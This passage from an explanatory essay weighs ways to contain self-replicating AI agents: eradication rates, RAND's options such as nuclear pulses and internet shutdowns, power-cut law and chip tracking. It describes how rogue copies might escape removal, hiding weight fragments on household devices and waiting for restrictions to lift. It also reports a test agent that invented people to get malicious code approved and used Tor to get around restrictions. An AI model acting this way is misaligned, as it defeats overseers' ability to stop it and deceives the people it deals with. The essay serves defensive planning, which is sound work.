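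Copies may also improve over time. Nolan reported a gain from 45% to 84% for copies with notes from earlier ones. If set-up were the only step that could fail, that gain would raise b from 0.231 to 0.431. A d of 0.5 would still exceed b, but with ten launches a day, the remaining population would rise from about 37 to about 145. Defenders also learn from each case and can share descriptions of what they found, so it isn't obvious who would learn faster.

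### Suppression and eradication

Suppression means keeping the number of running copies low, while eradication means bringing it to zero and keeping it there without continued effort. The 37 instances in the example are only suppressed, because defenders have to stop about 19 a day for as long as people keep launching ten a day.

ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to make systems harder to infect but also to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay". This advice is sensible because anyone with a stored copy of a worm could release it again.

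Eradication doesn't require destroying every stored copy. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, though laboratories in the United States and Russia still keep the virus. They guard it carefully, so the equivalent of i is close to zero. Nobody can guard weights that thousands of people have downloaded, but i depends on how many of those people launch a harmful agent, and that number can change a lot.

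Punishing operators could lower it. Closing their accounts without finding them might not, since an operator like the ticket reseller can rent another server the same afternoon. Relaunches of this kind rise with the number of stops. If 60% of stops led to a replacement, a removal rate of 0.5 would have the effect of a rate of 0.2, which is below 0.231, and the population would grow even if nobody else launched anything. With these rates, the population grows when more than about 54% of stops lead to a replacement. Police who arrest one persistent operator may therefore reduce the number of copies more than a cloud company that closes his account ten times.

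Fewer people also launch agents on a model as better ones appear, and halving i halves the number of agents that remain. Whether this counts as progress depends on which agents someone is trying to stop. The agents running on Qwen3.6-27B may disappear while the same people run the same fraud on its successor, which might be better at copying itself.

If launches fell from ten a day to ten a year and d stayed at 0.5, there would be no running copies about 93% of the time. The weights would still be on thousands of disks, so a new outbreak could begin on any day and defenders would have to keep watching. Most outbreaks would be small and end within a week or two.

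## Shutdown measures that would affect whole networks or regions

If defenders can't find an agent's copies one by one, they could cut off something that every computer in a network or region shares, such as electricity. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an off switch works only if people can spot the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Blacking out a region avoids much of the tracing, but it is far more hazardous because hospitals and water pumps lose power too.

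A shutdown measure does more damage the more other people rely on what it shuts off. When a cloud company shuts down the ticket reseller's server, only the reseller loses anything. A week-long regional blackout would do the same damage whether the region held one copy of his agent or a million, so it makes sense only against agents that threaten comparable damage.

### Three options that RAND examined

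*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the American research institute RAND, examines measures the United States could in theory take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. It assumes an extreme case in which an AI has spread around the world or soon will, threatens people on a large scale and can survive without human maintainers.

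| Measure | Intended effect | Damage to everyone else | Vermeer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions near the edge of space | Destroy electronics and power supplies | Loss of electricity, communications and computing, and a risk of nuclear war | Probably not viable |
| Shutting down the internet | Stop copies from spreading and coordinating | Severe disruption to finance, public safety and infrastructure | Unlikely to be complete, and wouldn't remove the AI |
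| "Digital vermin" | Use up the computing power the AI needs | Less computing power for others, and possibly a second outbreak to control | Speculative |
| "Hunter/killer AI" | Find and delete copies | Possible loss of control over the hunter | Speculative, though software looks more promising than the other options |

#### Nuclear pulses

A nuclear warhead that explodes at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse. On the ground, the fastest part of the pulse can reach 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna and ruin small components connected to it.

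Buildings weaken an electromagnetic pulse. Windowless metal siding reduces it tenfold, and Vermeer suspects that large computing facilities would be especially well shielded. Equipment attached to long cables is more vulnerable. The pulse might therefore damage the power grid more than the GPUs, although losing the grid could still stop the GPUs once backup generators ran out of fuel.

Each explosion would produce at least three-quarters of the maximum field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one. Other nuclear powers could mistake them for the start of a war and retaliate.

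The AI might also recover from backups or shielded machines, while people would have lost the computers and electricity they needed to fight it. Vermeer thinks that if authorities knew where the AI was running, they would do better to cut power to that group of data centres or that region.

#### Shutting down the internet

Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the internet, which governments could combine.

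- **Routing.** The internet is made up of separate networks that tell one another which addresses they can reach. If all the largest backbone companies withdrew this information at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, though, and a capable AI might find routes through smaller networks.
- **Domain names.** Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the domain name system, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. This makes the system an easier target than routing. But other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would work for about a day, and an AI that had saved numeric addresses wouldn't need lookups at all.
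- **Physical connections.** There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks connect, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites, links within countries and technology companies' private cables would still carry some.

During a network shutdown, agents with their own copy of an open-weight model would keep running offline. They would make new copies more slowly, but the shutdown could also slow the defenders, who use the internet to trace copies and warn the owners of infected machines. A shutdown would stop agents that depend on a hosted model, but the model's provider could do that without disconnecting anyone else.

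#### Software that hunts other software

Digital vermin would spread to as many computers as possible and use up their processing power, leaving less for the AI. They would have to change themselves to survive in new places and resist the AI's attempts to delete them. Vermeer suggests building in a kill switch, but the AI might find and use it.

Hunter/killer AI would break into infected machines and remove the copies there. It might need as much independence as the AI it was hunting, and Vermeer doubts that people could control it if it did. Its one large advantage would be computing power, because its owners could run it on whole data centres while a fugitive AI would have only the machines it could steal.

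Vermeer suggests layering the measures, for example by sending out the hunting software first, then shutting down the internet, and keeping nuclear pulses as a last resort. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, prefers to cut off the AI's infrastructure first and then use the hunters to remove what is left, because hunters can't quickly deprive the AI of power or connections. But if containing the AI means disconnecting its network, the hunters will need another way to reach the copies.

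### Cutting power, and when to do it

The local power cut that Vermeer prefers could be slow to arrange lawfully and might not shut the data centre down. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) consider a moderately dangerous agent on hardware that investigators have identified. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut power to that hardware today. If the companies involved wouldn't act voluntarily, the government would probably have to go to court. Even if the data centre were then cut off from the grid, it might keep running on backup power, as data centres did in two recent disconnections.

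Colgan and colleagues put disconnection from the grid last in a series of six escalating responses because it is the least precise and costs the most. Earlier steps include revoking the agent's credentials and having the data-centre operator turn off the machines. Colgan and colleagues also accept that a power cut is unlikely to work if the agent can move to other hardware before anyone detects it and issues an order. Palisade's agents needed 30 to 60 minutes to make a copy, and few courts could issue an order in that time.

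Gruetzemacher sorts shutdown measures into three classes: targeted steps that affect at most a single data centre, restrictions on networks and computing, and widespread shutdowns of power and other critical infrastructure. He proposes that authorities move up a class when the damage from the incident is about as large as the damage the next class would cause.

Authorities who followed this rule literally would act too late against agents that multiply. If the damage doubles every three days along with the number of copies, an incident that has done a tenth of the threshold damage will reach the threshold in about ten days. It would be better to compare the harm a shutdown would cause with the damage that authorities expect if they do nothing. That requires a forecast, though, and if the forecast is wrong, authorities could black out a country needlessly. For the most severe class, Gruetzemacher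 wants extremely strong evidence and approval from the highest political level.

Gruetzemacher expects that a contained AI would probably restart once the shutdown measures end unless someone had removed it first. He describes an AI that hides pieces of its weights on household devices and leaves a small program to monitor the news for signs that restrictions are easing. The surest remedy would be to keep the restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the network and computing equipment, but anyone with a stored copy of open weights could still launch another agent.

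Governments can reduce the harm from a shutdown by preparing for it. Gruetzemacher's priorities include food supplies, medicines and backup power. A region that could manage for a week without the internet would suffer less if it disconnected, and its leaders would probably be more willing to disconnect it.

### What Barnett thinks governments could not undo

Barnett cites Vermeer's study as an example of how far governments might have to go. If a released model were catastrophically dangerous and could obtain computing power, copy itself and adapt to shutdown attempts, he thinks that stopping it could be extraordinarily difficult and that even nuclear pulses might not be enough. He adds that some models with these abilities might spread widely but be far from capable of large-scale harm.

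Barnett lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the option to restrain AI development, and rates how reversible each one is.

| Rating | Ways to lose the option |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Training methods keep getting more efficient; a new approach to AI makes limits on training ineffective; someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases such a model; someone releases autonomous models |
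| Difficult to reverse | Governments can't track existing chips; they can't track new chip production; developers can train across many small sites; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; international politics make agreement harder |
| Reversible | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; threats against violators aren't credible |

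The ratings are about restraining a whole technology, so they don't show whether someone can halt a particular agent. Releasing a dangerous model and releasing autonomous models get the same rating, although autonomous agents also need machines that nobody can find or turn off.

Barnett also marks which problems make others worse. He doesn't link untracked chips to the release of autonomous models, although agents running on untracked chips would presumably be the hardest to stop. If governments knew where every suitable chip was, releasing autonomous models might deserve a milder rating.

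### Tracking chips in small numbers

Barnett's remedy is to keep AI hardware concentrated and tracked. He wants governments to locate existing stockpiles, act against smuggling and limit chip production to a few producers. New chips would work only if they reported their location. Governments would also limit small buyers' direct purchases, though these buyers could rent computing power from large data centres instead.

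This would give authorities something narrower than a power grid to cut off. The system he has in mind mainly restricts training, and people could keep using existing models. For a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would also have to control inference, even on small clusters, by looking for forbidden work on the chips or checking that they ran only approved models.

A draft treaty that Barnett helped write suggests how hard that would be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. In its timetable, governments locate clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The rest take two years, and the entry for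 a single H100 is "Never".

Scher and colleagues chose this limit to prevent large training runs. A run of the size they want to ban would take two years on 16 H100s. The limit does much less to restrict agents. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so one of the top open models would just fit on the largest cluster exempt from monitoring. Scher and colleagues concede in the draft that governments can't feasibly stop people from using weights that are already public.

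To control inference on a few chips, governments would have to lower the limit to one or two H100s, or less. They would need records of every sale, including high-end gaming cards, and would have to find the cards already in people's homes. Electricity bills wouldn't help much, since an H100 draws about 700 watts, less than a typical hairdryer. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A search that missed one in a thousand would leave 100 to 1,000 chips, each able to run a model like Qwen3.6-27B.

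Chips that reported their location would make the search easier, but Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take another two to five years to develop. Factories would then need time to produce them, and older chips would lack the feature unless someone retrofitted them. A register of AI chips would probably also leave out devices like the fifteen TV boxes on which Anthropic's researchers ran Gemma.

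Governments couldn't begin this work after an outbreak. If copies doubled every few days, they would far outpace a two-year search for small clusters.

### Preparing for agents that nobody has seen

No agent outside its developer's control has yet shown that it can buy or steal enough hardware, hold it for months, and evade people trying to remove it, as these scenarios require. OpenAI's agents ran on OpenAI's machines, and the Toronto worm spread through a network without active defences. Air and colleagues accept that current systems may have no lasting motivation to copy themselves. They add that an agent running on one of the most capable closed models would first have to steal or recreate that model's weights, and might then need specialised infrastructure and far more hardware. Smaller open-weight models largely avoid these obstacles.

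Some critics think people are treating the scenarios themselves as evidence. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) responds to reports that AI companies are rehearsing for a catastrophe, probably a cyberattack, within six to twelve months. He compares these reports to thirty years of similar warnings in American cybersecurity policy, in which serious people's fear became a reason for others to be afraid. His criticism is a good reason, before planning a blackout, to ask what an agent has done. But the earlier warnings were about different technology, so their failure is weak evidence about agents that can copy themselves.

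One incident this year offers some support to each side. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) quotes the UK's AI Security Institute on an agent that, during a security test, tried to put malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to persuade a real maintainer to approve the code. A fugitive agent would need this kind of skill to get help from strangers. However, the agent also used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, which set off the institute's first alert.

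Barnett argues for taking precautions now, before the evidence is clear, because there is no obvious point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can predict before training what a model will be able to do. Governments might learn only afterwards that they had crossed a threshold. His argument doesn't depend on any of today's agents being dangerous.

That is a reasonable answer to critics who want to wait until a fugitive agent proves dangerous, but it doesn't show which precautions justify the burden they impose. It best supports measures that impose little burden, such as keeping records of large chip sales, which would also help investigators trace ordinary criminals. Limiting sales to small buyers is harder to justify because students, hobbyists and small firms would lose the ability to own their hardware, even if no dangerous agent ever appeared.
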